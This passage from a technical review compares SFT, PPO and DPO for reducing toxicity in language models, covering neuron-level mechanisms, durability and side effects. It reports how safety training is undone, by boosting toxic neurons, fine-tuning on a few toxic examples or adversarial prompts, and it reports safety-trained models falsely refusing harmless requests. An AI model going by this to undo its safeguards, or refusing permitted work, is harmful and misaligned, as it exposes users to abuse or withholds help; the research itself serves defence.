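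DPO had barely changed the directions of the toxic neurons' keys and values. The neurons had become less active because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the internal state, which now matched their keys less well. As a two-number example, suppose the state is (1, 1) and a toxic neuron's key is (1, 2). The match is 3, and the neuron is active. Shifting the state by (−1, −1.5) gives (0, −0.5), which lowers the match to −1. The neuron now adds almost nothing, although its key and value are unchanged. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses toxic neurons rather than removing them.

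Much of the shift came from inactive neurons, which in GPT-2 have slightly negative activations rather than zero. DPO moved the output weights of many of these neurons slightly in the direction opposite to the overall shift, and multiplying these changes by negative activations reversed their direction. With invented numbers, an activation of −0.1 times a weight change of −0.001 contributes +0.0001, so 10,000 such neurons would shift the state by 1. No single neuron has to change much, which may be why the model kept its other abilities.

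The researchers multiplied the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-trained model. Toxicity returned to 0.458, about its original level, without retraining or loss of fluency. This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still work, but weaker evidence that DPO reduces toxicity mainly by avoiding them, because the comparison doesn't include the original GPT-2 with the same boost. In the two-number example, the boost would turn a match of −1 into −10 and the neuron would stay inactive, so the boost probably acts through toxic neurons that are still somewhat active after DPO.

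### Small shifts across many neurons

Yang and colleagues, with Lee as a co-author, measured how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons explain. After training four base models on the same pairs, they ran each original model again, but set the activations of selected neurons to their average values in the DPO-trained version, a technique called activation patching. If those neurons explain the effect, toxicity should fall about as far as it does after DPO. The table shows Detoxify scores on the challenging prompts:

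| | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.488 | 0.507 | 0.496 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.241 |
| Original, 256 most toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Original, all neurons that moved away from toxicity patched | 0.139 | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.278 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, about 17% or 18% in Mistral (depending on which reported post-DPO score is used), and only 2% to 3% in the other two models. These figures correct the earlier account, which attributed the reduction mainly to toxic neurons.

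The rest of the effect comes from slight changes in a very large number of neurons. A neuron adds its activation times its value, so a negative activation reverses its influence. If its value points away from toxicity and its activation is negative, it makes the text slightly more toxic, and raising the activation towards zero helps. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that moved away from toxicity into four groups on this basis:

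| Value points | Activation before DPO | Typical change | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Down | 6.9% | 28.8% | 29.7% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Down | 39.1% | 21.3% | 20.3% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Up | 3.2% | 21.3% | 20.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Up | 50.9% | 28.6% | 29.8% | 25.5% |

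The percentages are shares of these neurons, not of the reduction in toxicity. To estimate how much each group contributed to that reduction, the researchers patched the groups one after another. In GPT-2 Medium, patching the active toxic neurons lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.407. Adding the neurons in the last row lowered it to 0.216, and adding the remaining two groups lowered it to 0.139. In Llama, the same first two steps lowered the score only from 0.496 to 0.465, and most of the reduction came with the other two groups. The size of each drop may depend on the patching order, so these results don't give each group's exact contribution.

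Between 42% and 48% of all neurons moved the other way, towards toxicity, so DPO's effect is the difference between two large opposing movements. Patching left out the neurons that moved towards toxicity, which probably explains why it beat DPO in two models. But the researchers had chosen to patch neurons whose changes lowered toxicity according to their probe, so some reduction was to be expected. The grouping also assumes toxicity is a single direction. When they used three directions in GPT-2 Medium, covering strong obscenities, milder insults and sexual language, about three-quarters of the values pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another.

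In a more independent check, which used no information from the DPO-trained models, the researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, up or down depending on the direction of their value vectors. Toxicity fell at least as much as it did after DPO in all four models, so tiny changes can evidently be enough if they are widespread. Text prediction became slightly worse by one measure. The overlap between Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

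Both studies found that DPO leaves the toxic neurons almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues add that small disruptions anywhere in the model might bring toxic completions back, because the protection is spread so thinly.

### Reversal by later fine-tuning

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tested how well detoxification survives further training. They argue that DPO and similar methods are superficial, citing earlier research in which probes could still detect harmful directions in the trained models' internal states. They did not repeat the probing on their own models.

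Their remedy, REPO, uses the same toxic and benign pairs as DPO but also trains on the internal state. A small classifier, the discriminator, looks at the state at each token and guesses whether the completion is toxic. The language model learns to make that guess harder:

L = α × L_keep − (1 − α) × L_guess

L_keep protects normal behaviour. It is the KL divergence between the original and edited models' next-token predictions on benign completions. L_guess is the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. It is 0.11 when the discriminator gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. The discriminator trains to reduce this loss while the language model trains to increase it. The final state determines the logits, so if the state after an insult looks like the state after a polite remark, the model should have no particular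 tendency to continue with more abuse.

For the durability test, the researchers fine-tuned the detoxified models for three passes on either ten toxic completions or a larger set of benign ones. The table gives Perspective scores on the challenging RealToxicityPrompts:

| Model and method | Original | Detoxified | After toxic fine-tuning | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 |
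| GPT-2 Medium, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 |
| Gemma-2B, DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 |
| Gemma-2B, REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 |

Further training on ten toxic examples undid 46% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2 Medium and 25% in Gemma-2B. REPO's reduction was more durable, with losses of 29% and 15%. The two DPO results for Gemma-2B after further training are identical to three decimals, as are the corresponding results on a second test set. This may be a copying error, so the apparent damage from benign fine-tuning in that model needs confirmation.

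REPO's advantage may also come partly from stronger training. Its learning rate was five times DPO's in both models, and it changed the weights more. Sepahvand and colleagues cite evidence that models further from their starting weights are harder to return to their old behaviour, but they didn't test whether DPO's effect would last longer with a higher learning rate. Training on internal states doesn't guarantee durability either. GPT-2 Medium scored 0.332 after training with Circuit Breakers, another method of this kind, but 0.678 after subsequent toxic fine-tuning, well above the original.

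The word "erasure" also needs qualification, because REPO left the keys and values of the most toxic neurons nearly unchanged, much as DPO did. REPO mainly changed how active those neurons became.

### Comparable evidence on SFT and PPO

DPO's changes were small and widespread, and Lee and colleagues suspected this was because the method limits how far the model moves from the reference model. If so, PPO with a KL penalty should make similar changes, while SFT, which usually has no such penalty, could make larger and more concentrated ones.

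The nearest test of PPO is a student project on sentiment, *Are PPO-ed Language Models Hackable?* Anand and Getzen (2024) rewarded GPT-2 for writing positive text, which raised its average sentiment score from 0.27 to 0.80. Almost all the weight vectors kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the originals (1 means the same direction), and neurons that promote words like "useless" and "horrendous" still did so. Boosting these neurons tenfold lowered the score to 0.43, undoing about 70% of the improvement. This resembles the pattern for DPO, except that some negative neurons were more active after PPO. Anand and Getzen also tried rewarding the model for changing its negative neurons, but found no setting that changed them enough without making the text unstable.

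For SFT, the closest evidence concerns unsafe requests. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied SFT, DPO and a method that directly penalises unsafe answers, mostly on artificial data with some checks on Llama models. It reports that all three only minimally changed the weights of the neuron layers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that its findings about safety training and model weights also held with DPO. These results suggest that small changes are common to several methods, with or without a KL penalty.

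Small changes may still work in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared SFT with ORPO, which adds a penalty on rejected answers, in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, one component of the attention mechanism worked against refusals after SFT, and its effect was less than half as strong after ORPO. They attribute such differences to the training method, but SFT used 20,000 prompts and ORPO about 11,000, so the data may have contributed.

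The most direct evidence on whether the effects of SFT last also concerns refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, used SFT to train Llama and Qwen chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters until they gave no unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests. Fine-tuning all the models' weights on 100 harmless instructions then raised the rate of unsafe answers to between 60% and 86%. The researchers did not test PPO.

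The loss was just as easy to reverse, as ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to 0%. In Llama, copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the damaged one restored 97% of its original preference for refusing, so the model had evidently kept the information it needed to recognise a harmful request. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples did less damage when it updated only LoRA adapters, and the unsafe rate stayed below 25%.

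*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect the reduction to be fragile whichever method produced it. The paper treats a language model as a way of compressing all its training data. Under its assumptions, training on a little new data worsens the fit to each earlier dataset roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the safety behaviour should deteriorate on the order of 10,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining. The derivation treats all the data as if the model had learned them together, so it can't show any difference between SFT, PPO and DPO.

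The amount of safety training may also affect how well the reduction lasts. In *LoX* (2025), Llama-2-7B kept more of its safety through later fine-tuning when DPO had used more preference data. But Ji and colleagues report that more deeply aligned models return faster towards their pretrained behaviour when trained in the opposite direction. The findings may be compatible, since a model can lose safety faster at first and still end up safer.

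Researchers have mainly studied DPO when testing whether toxicity reductions are shallow, so they cannot yet rank the three methods. SFT may also reduce toxicity less to begin with. When Sepahvand and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on only the benign halves of the pairs, toxicity fell only from 0.512 to 0.445. A proper comparison would use SFT, PPO and DPO to bring separate copies of one chat model to the same toxicity rate, then give each copy the same further training.

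### Hosted and downloadable models

How much a shallow change matters depends on who can alter the model. Users of a hosted model only send prompts and receive text, so they can't boost its neurons. They can fine-tune its weights only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service, and the provider can then test the result before releasing it.

In tests by Sepahvand and colleagues, prompts designed to provoke abuse raised the toxicity of DPO-trained GPT-2 Medium from 0.224 to 0.660, but that of the REPO-trained version only from 0.206 to 0.208. The toxicity of DPO-trained Gemma-2B rose only from 0.244 to 0.269. The test was severe because the attack relied on access to the original model's internals, which users of a closed service don't have.

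Providers can also weaken their own detoxification when they update a model, since even harmless fine-tuning data can raise toxicity. They should therefore repeat the toxicity tests after every update. If toxicity responds to fine-tuning as refusals do, adding a few detoxification examples might reverse the increase.

Anyone can alter a model that is available for download, and no method tested so far prevents a determined person from restoring its abusive output. Someone who wants abusive text can also often download the base version instead, so making the chat version harder to reverse may add little protection against deliberate misuse. A lasting reduction is more useful to well-meaning developers who adapt a chat model for their own product and never measure its toxicity. Benign fine-tuning raised GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score by 0.013 after DPO and by 0.001 after REPO, so in that model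 the choice of method would make little practical difference to these developers.

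## Side effects on refusals, fluency, diversity and dialects

Training can produce a lasting reduction in toxicity and still make the assistant worse. Suppose the toy model has a fourth completion, R, a refusal such as "I can't discuss this". After training, the probabilities are 0.30 for the apology A, 0.15 for the curt correction B, 0.05 for the insult C and 0.50 for R. The toxicity rate is 5%, the same as for Policy 1 in the earlier comparison, but half of the users who complain about a wrong answer never get the right one. A model that gives everyone the same bland reply, or one that avoids any mention of Muslims or gay people, would score just as well.

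### Refusals of harmless requests

A false refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to reply to a colleague who called the user an idiot, or about what a slur in an old novel means. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks for false refusals, XSTest and OR-Bench, which consist of harmless prompts containing words that look risky. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), models become too ready to refuse after safety training with either SFT or RLHF.

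Stock refusal phrases in the training data are one cause of false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each safety reply into a refusal statement and a reason for refusing, and reports that the statement contributes significantly to false refusals. This is likely because the same opening follows hundreds of different prompts, so the model can reduce its loss by producing that opening whenever it sees risky words. Stock refusals in the preferred responses of DPO pairs could have the same effect. Developers who write benign completions for abusive messages should therefore write real answers where they can. They can also add harmless prompts that look toxic, paired with proper answers, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* calls the most straightforward remedy.

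Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, compared SFT, PPO and DPO on several side effects at once. Their safety tests measure answers to harmful requests, not abusive wording. They started from a LLaMA-7B model that had gone through SFT on general instructions, then trained copies of it with PPO and DPO on the same mixture of general and safety preferences. Llama-3.1-70B judged the replies against reference answers. These results are for a sampling temperature of 0.1, at which a model nearly always chooses its most probable tokens:

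| Measure | Prompts | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | BeaverTails | 57.9% | 18.0% | 12.6% |
| Unsafe answers | DataAdvisor | 91.4% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| False refusals | AlpacaEval | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| False refusals | Sequential Instructions | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| At least as concise as the reference | AlpacaEval | 53% | 58% | 32% |

The SFT column is weak evidence about SFT as a method, because that model was not trained on safety data. PPO and DPO had the same starting point and data, so comparing them is fairer. Each was safer on one of the two sets of harmful requests. DPO's good result may also be specific to LLaMA. At a temperature of 1, DPO-trained Qwen2 gave unsafe answers to 42% of the prompts in each set, compared with 11% and 2% for LLaMA. There was no PPO run on Qwen2.

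False refusals were rare with every method, but the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, which are much easier than the risky-looking prompts in XSTest. At a temperature of 1, PPO's false refusal rate on AlpacaEval rose to 5.2%, while DPO's stayed at 2.2%. While tuning PPO, Janiak and colleagues saw false refusals rise steeply once the KL divergence from the reference model exceeded 6, so they set the penalty to keep it below that level. They don't explain the rise, but the reward model may have learned from the safety pairs to score refusals highly, and PPO may have exploited this more as it moved further from the reference model.

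DPO's replies were the least concise. Some of the extra length was useful, because its replies to harmful requests more often included constructive guidance, but the extra length in replies to harmless prompts was mostly padding. The conciseness scores are less reliable than the safety scores, since human annotators agreed with the judge on 63% of conciseness decisions and 98% of safety decisions.

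### Refusals that hide a lack of fluency

A model can also have a perfect refusal rate because it is incapable of answering. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Hausa, a West African language. They trained it on safety data translated from English, using either 3,000 human-corrected examples or those plus 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. They applied SFT first, then DPO. Google's Gemini model judged the replies to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts.

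Every version, including the untrained one, refused all the harmful requests. But the judge rated 96% of the untrained model's refusals as low quality, and the researchers often found that the model had failed to engage with the Hausa prompt at all. The other measures reveal more:

| Training | False refusals | Language quality of refusals (0 to 1) | Helpfulness on harmless prompts (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
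| None | 9.6% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. But on all three measures in the table, the DPO models are almost back to the untrained model's level, so DPO may instead have undone most of what SFT taught. Either way, the low rate of false refusals did not come with helpful answers. Higher DPO learning rates also made text less fluent in the multilingual experiments described earlier, though to a much smaller degree.

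### Loss of variety

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, provided early evidence that PPO makes a model's completions more alike. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reddit posts, then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After PPO with a reward model, summaries of the same post were much more similar in wording and meaning than after SFT. In initial tests on general instructions, they found no meaningful difference between PPO and SFT, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

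The formula for PPO's optimum suggests one cause of the loss of variety, because dividing by a small β magnifies any difference in reward. Kirk and colleagues used a β of 0.05. If the reward for the apology A were only 0.2 higher than for the correction B, the odds of A against B would grow by a factor of exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, from 5:3 to about 91:1. The formula also predicts that a stronger KL penalty preserves variety. But variety fell further when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

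Later results are more mixed. In the LLaMA experiments of Janiak and colleagues, DPO slightly reduced variety in meaning on all four test sets at a temperature of 1, while PPO reduced it on two and increased it on the other two. No score differed by more than 0.03 from the SFT model's, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.37.

The data may matter more than the method here too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed two versions of the open 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. In the first version, SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and DPO removed another 4 percentage points. The second version started from the first version's SFT model and trained on examples from more sources, which reduced the loss to 38%, but DPO then removed another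 23 points. Both versions ended with little more than a third of the original variety. Models that skipped SFT and DPO kept 93%, but their reinforcement learning mostly used checkable tasks such as mathematics and did not use a toxicity classifier.

Detoxification is supposed to remove some variety, since insults are part of it. Karouzos and colleagues faced a similar problem with wrong answers, so they also measured variety among correct answers alone. The same adjustment works for toxicity. In the original toy model, two random completions differ 62% of the time, compared with 52% under Policy 1 and 10% under Policy 2. Among benign completions alone, the figures are 47%, 47% and 0%, because Policy 2's benign completions are all the same apology. Policy 1 loses almost no benign variety.

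### Forgetting other abilities

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with its target. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained chat models with up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the average change on the others, which included two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a larger model. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

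| Target task | SFT, target | SFT, other tasks | GRPO, target | GRPO, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then learned less of the target task. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most runs, so the researchers attributed GRPO's lower forgetting to its use of the model's own fresh completions. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, but sampling new answers before each pass through the data removed most of it. This is a reason to keep sampling and filtering benign replies during SFT, even if one round has already reduced toxicity.

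Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that models forget less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. They traced the difference to KL divergence, which measures how far a model's answers on the new task have moved from the original model's. Models with greater divergence forgot more. Divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues report that this relationship did not always hold in their experiments.

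Neither study tested DPO, but Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method, SimPO, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so training against incorrect answers did not by itself reduce forgetting. DPO might cause less because it uses a reference model, which SimPO lacks. These experiments also rewarded answers that a program could check, and PPO with a fallible toxicity classifier could drift in ways they did not test.

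### Dialects and mentions of minority groups

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) describe fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, essentially SFT, as a way to make a model forget toxicity. They applied it and three methods that steer or filter text during generation to GPT-2 Medium, then examined what else the model lost. Their test data included harmless tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, their term for the dialect closer to standard American usage.

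Detoxification raised perplexity disproportionately on African-American English and on harmless tweets that mention minority groups. One of the steering methods multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. Crowd workers who compared completions with those of the original GPT-2 also found that quality fell more after African-American English prompts. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject.

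Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found similar harm from filtering the pretraining data. They trained a base model with 1.4 billion parameters on web text, then trained others from scratch after removing documents with high Perspective scores. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. Filtering made the models worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially African-American English tweets and text about women or minority ethnic groups. The model trained on unfiltered text predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well.

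A scorer's mistakes can also distort the training target. Of the strictly filtered model's completions with a Perspective score above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". After strong detoxification, most completions that Perspective rated as very likely toxic were harmless according to human raters. Further training against Perspective at that point could mainly have taught the model to avoid mentioning gay people. Perspective also gave higher toxicity scores to completions of African-American English prompts than to completions of White-aligned ones, but human raters found no clear difference.

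Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace this bias to the labelled comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so classifiers learn to associate the names of those groups with toxicity.

Such a scorer can do harm through SFT, PPO or DPO. Suppose B is a harmless reply in African-American English that the scorer wrongly calls toxic:

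- In SFT, the filter deletes B from the model's own replies, and only A remains as an example.
- In PPO, B earns −1, the same reward as the insult C.
- In DPO, the scorer labels B as a rejected completion. Half the pairs now prefer A to B, and half prefer A to C. With a correct scorer, half would prefer A to C and half B to C.

B starts at 0.30. After one step of size 1, with β = 1 for DPO, its probability is:

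| Method | Correct scorer | Biased scorer |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on filtered replies | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| PPO | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| DPO | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Every method turns a small gain for B into a large loss. With longer training, PPO's optimum for β = 0.5 would give B a probability of 1.1%, compared with 37% under a correct scorer. DPO is especially vulnerable when A and B say the same thing in different dialects, because the model then learns mostly to avoid B's dialect. SFT is the simplest to correct, because people can add benign replies in the dialect regardless of their scores. For PPO and DPO, developers can compare the scorer's errors across dialects before using it, or train a scorer to recognise mentions of minority groups, as Faal and colleagues did.

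The two 2021 studies used base models and tested neither PPO nor DPO, so they don't show how large the harm is in a current chat model. Newer evidence on chat models shows related harm across languages, including the poor Hausa replies after DPO and, in Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiments, answers in the wrong language after English training.

This kind of harm may not show up in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove that filtering a model's completions barely raises its loss per token, even if the filter is heavily biased against one group. Training can have a similar effect. If it makes every 100-token text about a group 100 times less likely, the loss on those texts rises by only ln(100)/100, or 0.046 per token, and perplexity rises by less than 5%, even though the model would almost never bring up the group. Developers can check for avoidance by counting how often the model mentions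 each group before and after training, and by reading its answers to questions about them.

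## What the methods cost and how developers combine them

The cost of detoxification includes computing, training data, the search for good settings and testing for side effects. SFT is the cheapest method to run and PPO the most expensive, but memory-saving techniques narrow the gap, and data can cost more than computing. Many developers start with SFT and then apply DPO or reinforcement learning, so they pay for more than one method.

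### Memory

During training, graphics processors must hold the model in memory, along with several extra numbers for each parameter being trained. With Adam, the usual optimiser, and a common mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen parameter takes only the 2 bytes for its weight. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB if all of it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

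| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | – | 112 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| PPO with a separate value model | Policy and value model | Reference model and scorer | 238 GB plus the scorer |
| PPO with a value head on the policy | Policy | Reference model and scorer | 126 GB plus the scorer |

Using a 125-million-parameter classifier as the scorer adds 0.25 GB of memory, while using a 7-billion-parameter reward model adds 14 GB. The totals exclude activations (the intermediate results stored to compute gradients) and the memory PPO uses while generating text.

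A value head is an extra output layer on the policy, so it adds almost no memory, and PPO with a value head needs about as much memory as DPO. Because DPO's dataset is fixed, the software can compute the reference model's probabilities once, store them and unload the model before training. Lambert writes that this halves peak memory, but in full fine-tuning it saves only 14 GB of 126 GB, or 11%.

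Low-rank adapters (LoRA) save much more memory because the original weights stay frozen. If the adapters contain 1% as many parameters as the model, SFT needs 14 GB for the frozen weights and about 1 GB for the adapters. DPO needs no more than SFT, because the policy becomes the reference model when the adapters are switched off. PPO with a value head needs about 15 GB plus memory for the scorer. The halving Lambert describes would apply to a developer who uses adapters but loads a separate reference model, because removing that model cuts the total from 29 GB to 15 GB.

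Storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each shrinks them to 3.5 GB. Klein and Nabi trained Mistral-7B this way on a single A10G, a GPU with 24 GB of memory. Actual savings can be smaller than these calculations suggest. *Simplifying Large Language Model Alignment and Detoxification* (Byun, 2024) cites a threefold reduction in memory for GPT-3. Adapters may also reduce toxicity less than full fine-tuning does, as Li and colleagues found when they trained BLOOM using DPO with and without adapters.

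*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that memory use for 8-billion-parameter models peaked at 63 to 65 GB with SFT and at 80 GB with DPO. The difference fits the estimate for the reference model, since it is close to the 16 GB that a frozen copy of such a model takes.

### Training time

Training runs each text forward through the model and then backward to compute gradients, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If one forward pass over a completion takes 1 unit of computation, SFT takes 3 units per example. For each pair, DPO runs two completions forward and backward through the policy (6 units) and forward through the reference model (2 units). A pair should therefore take about 2.7 times as long as an SFT example of similar length.

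*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which did not concern toxicity, reports a similar ratio. Three passes over the data on one H100 processor took an estimated 11.0 hours with SFT and 32.6 hours with DPO. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, one pass took 1.05 to 1.12 hours with SFT and 1.35 hours with DPO, an increase of only 20% to 30%. Differences in data and software can evidently affect training time more than the number of passes through the model.

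PPO also has to generate text, which is slow because each token depends on the ones before it. Klein and Nabi report that PPO took 4 times as long as their own method and DPO 2.33 times as long. Their method took about 1.5 hours, so on the same processor PPO would have taken about 6 hours and DPO about 3.5 hours. They give no time for SFT. In the toxicity experiment by Li, Dong and colleagues, PPO took about 65% longer than SFT.

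Klein and Nabi's ratios depend partly on the software. In their tests, SimPO took 3.5 times as long as their method and longer than DPO, even though SimPO has no reference model. They used Hugging Face's code for DPO and the original researchers' code for SimPO. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), by contrast, SimPO took 3 hours 11 minutes to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 27% less time than DPO on the same type and number of processors.

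The gap in computation between SFT and reinforcement learning can be much wider. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, quotes an early comparison in which PPO used 12 times as much computation as SFT. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that GRPO uses the most computation in its pipeline because every step generates several completions per prompt. Toxicity experiments often stop completions after 20 or 30 tokens, so they understate the computation needed to train on full chat replies.

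Training takes even more compute when toxic completions are rare. *Olmo 3* (2025), which trained a family of open models, discarded every group of completions with identical rewards and generated more to refill the batch. Suppose a detoxification run did the same with eight completions per group and a scorer that only passes or fails each one. At a toxicity rate of 3%, only 22% of groups would contain both passing and failing completions, so the model would have to generate about 37 completions for every useful group of eight. At 0.1%, it would have to generate about 1,000.

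DPO's training times don't include generating the pairs. The 24,576 steered Wikipedia pairs contain 49,152 completions, more than the 28,160 that Hu and colleagues' PPO run generated in 110 rounds. But several research teams have reused those pairs to train different models, whereas PPO has to generate new completions in every run.

### Data and labelling

Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, and a label from an AI model less than a cent. At those prices, labelling 24,576 pairs would cost roughly $25,000 to $250,000 with people and under $250 with a model. Lambert estimates that a small contract with a labelling company costs about $500,000, with the data delivered in batches over about six weeks. The first batches often contain more unusable data while the company and the developer refine the instructions.

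Developers can avoid much of this expense. According to Lambert, language models now write better SFT answers than most people can at scale. For DPO, developers can steer a model or rewrite text to produce pairs whose labels are known in advance. PPO can use a free classifier, but a team working in a language or dialect that existing classifiers handle badly may have to label thousands of texts to build its own. Some teams will also have to replace Perspective, a free scorer that is closing.

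Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. The rule only partly holds for toxicity labels, because annotators unfamiliar with African-American English tend to misjudge text written in it in the same direction. Paying for human labels won't remove that bias unless some of the annotators know the dialect.

Human labelling also exposes people to abuse, which can be distressing to read for hours. People who write calm SFT replies read abusive messages but needn't see toxic completions, while people who label DPO pairs read a toxic completion in nearly every pair. PPO needs no human readers during training, but people have usually read toxic text to build the scorer. Byun says three to ten raters judged each comment used to train Perspective, so a developer who adopts an existing classifier relies on toxic text that raters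 have already read.

Developers can reduce how much people have to read by letting a model label the clear cases and sending people only the difficult ones. Lambert describes this approach for preference data in general. In detoxification, the difficult cases would include veiled hate and sarcasm, so the remaining work might still be unpleasant. People also need to read some of the final model's completions, whichever method trained it.

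### Settings and failed runs

SFT has few important settings, mainly the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. DPO adds β, and PPO adds many more. *Value Drifts* (2025) used all three methods. For PPO, it first had to train a reward model with its own learning rate and batch size, then set the KL coefficient, sampling temperature and maximum response length, as well as the usual training settings. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take 27 runs for SFT's three main settings, 81 for DPO's four and 6,561 for PPO's eight.

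Nobody runs such a full search, so most teams start from published values, which don't always transfer. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an earlier family of open models, found that SFT and DPO needed much higher learning rates than a similar recipe for Llama 3.1 had used. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, searching again near the best ones, and repeating the best few settings with different random seeds.

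This search can take far more computing than the final run. Lambert estimates that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times as much computing as the last few training runs. Klein and Nabi estimate that they used 2,500 hours of processor time on experiments and tuning, enough for almost 1,700 runs of 1.5 hours. A method that halves the time per run but needs three times as many trial runs therefore takes more computing overall.

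SFT's loss, DPO's margin and PPO's reward can all improve while the completions get worse. Developers can catch this by testing saved checkpoints on abusive prompts and, as Lambert advises for DPO, reading sample completions.

General tests help catch a broken run of any kind. Lambert notes that post-training normally changes scores on tests such as MMLU, which measures knowledge, only a little, but they can fall by 10 to 20 points when something is badly wrong. Hardware also causes delays. The *Olmo 3* team's DPO runs stretched over several days because its computing cluster was unstable, and the team lost at least another day of reinforcement learning to stability problems.

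### Why SFT usually comes first

A base model often continues a question with more questions. SFT teaches it to answer, and Lambert treats this step as a prerequisite for online reinforcement learning and for collecting preferences about the model's replies. SFT also gives DPO and PPO a better reference model. The optimum for both methods is the reference model's distribution reweighted by reward, so a polite reply that is extremely unlikely under the reference model may stay unlikely after training.

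Suppose an apology has a reward of +1, an insult has −1, and β is 0.5. The optimum multiplies the odds of the apology against the insult by exp(4), or about 55. If the apology was 1,000 times less likely than the insult before training, it is still about 18 times less likely afterwards. PPO would also rarely sample the apology, whereas SFT can train on it directly.

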